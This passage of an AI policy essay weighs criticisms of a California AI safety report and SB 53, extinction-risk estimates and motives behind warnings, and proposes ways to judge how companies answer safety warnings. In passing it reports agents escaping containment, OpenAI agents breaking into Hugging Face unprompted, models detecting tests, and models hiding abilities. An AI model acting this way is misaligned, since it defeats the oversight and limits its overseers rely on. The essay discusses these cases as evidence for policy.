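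This criticism is stronger against the report's chapter on the internet than against its tobacco lesson. A cigarette company didn't need to foresee the future to disclose results already in its files. The Internet Governance Project also wrote in March 2025 that there was no evidence that frontier models had been a "game-changer" for threats such as malware. That claim looks much weaker now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face on their own.

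Other critics thought the report too gentle. Tech Policy Press criticized it for sidestepping liability, which the outlet said SB 1047 would have imposed on companies for mass casualties or for more than $500 million in damage. It also compared Newsom's decision to commission a study with the delaying tactics of tobacco and oil companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) similarly warns that those industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The paper also found that five of the 17 people who wrote one article on AI policy had not disclosed their ties to for-profit companies.

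The point about liability is strong, because lawsuits changed the tobacco industry more than disclosure rules did. The report answers that the lawsuits came after decades of avoidable deaths. As for delay, the study took nine months and led to a law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", but also called the bill much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

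### The case against the warnings

Some critics think the people warning of catastrophe are wrong. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and Amodei sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include much besides extinction. No experiment produced these figures. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but few passengers would board a plane if Boeing's head of safety gave them those odds.

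The incidents of 2026 are a better answer to the criticism than the common reply that even a 1% chance of extinction would be intolerable, because the 1% figure is also unsupported. Agents have escaped the systems meant to contain them, and models increasingly detect when people are testing them. These failures make it reasonable to ask a company to show that its next model is safe, even though they don't show that extinction is likely.

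Agreement among insiders is also weaker evidence of danger than it seems. People who fear that AI could end the world are more likely to work on AI safety, and people who doubt that AI will ever be very powerful are less likely to join a company built on the belief that it will. Senior staff at Anthropic may worry more because they know more, as Samuel Marks's remark implies, or because the people who believed most strongly in AI's power stayed and were promoted.

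Others call the warnings marketing. According to Axios, many people saw Evan Hubinger's post, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares by leaving early, which is stronger evidence against a marketing motive for him than for the company. Hinton and others had also given similar warnings for years before any share sale.

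A sincere warning can still make a product sound powerful. But a company that only wanted attention would presumably talk about danger while resisting rules that cost it money. The evidence is mixed. Amodei has proposed a law that would slow his company down, while a New York legislator says OpenAI has worked to weaken state proposals for outside audits.

A third group fears that regulation will protect the companies that ask for it. The Internet Governance Project argues that if governments had controlled the early internet, telephone companies would have made sure it didn't threaten their revenue. Some people who take the risk of catastrophe seriously also worry about concentrated power. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses Anthropic of recklessness and of trying to "consolidate power".

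Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, as SB 53 partly does by reserving its extra duties for large ones. But Bommasani and colleagues caution that small companies can also build influential and risky models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lawmakers may therefore have to burden some start-ups to cover every dangerous model.

### Judging a response before anyone knows who is right

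Even a worthwhile precaution against a rare disaster will usually look unnecessary afterward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a model for three months would cost a company $5 billion. Its safety staff think that releasing the model now has a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and that the delay would cut that chance to 1%. If they are right, the delay would prevent an expected $10 billion in damage (1% of $1 trillion), twice its cost. But there would still be a 98% chance that an immediate release caused no such damage, which would make the staff look like alarmists.

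If the true risk were 0.2%, the same delay would prevent only $1 billion in expected damage and would not be worth its cost. Outsiders can't tell from a single safe release which estimate was right, so they have to judge how the company made its decision.

People judging a company's response to a warning can start by asking whether it investigated. By a set date, someone with authority, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch, should run the test most likely to settle the disagreement. 3M failed to set a deadline for Rich Purdy's fish meal analysis. The person giving the warning also has a duty to make it testable. A researcher who says that a model hides its abilities can propose a test for this, but a company can't do much with a warning that names no system and no observation that would prove it wrong.

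The company should also record its reasons before the outcome is known, include the dissent, and let the dissenter reply. A company that had taken care could use this record to show what it knew at the time. Lawyers may object that the record could also end up in court, but Brown & Williamson's shortened minutes protected nobody once the longer versions came out.

Outside checks matter because an honest company can still misjudge its own product. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish a company's contractors from true third parties, who have no commercial or contractual ties to it. By that standard, the assessors now working inside OpenAI under negotiated terms fall between the two. Bommasani and colleagues also note that companies' terms of service often forbid independent safety research, and that more than 350 researchers and advocates asked in 2024 for legal protection for such research.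 Even the Internet Governance Project supports this protection, so people can favor outside testing without agreeing about how dangerous AI is.

A written policy is only weak evidence that any of this happens. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Microsoft 75% for its "speak-up culture", quoting the company's promise of anonymity and protection from retaliation. Boeing also had an anonymous channel, but its employees feared using it.

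Finally, the company should say in advance what would change its mind and what it would then do. Others could check a commitment like this one: "If a model escapes its test environment twice, we will stop training it until outside assessors approve a fix." DuPont's 1975 pledge had a consequence but no clear threshold, while Anthropic now has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress but hasn't promised to pause on reaching it.
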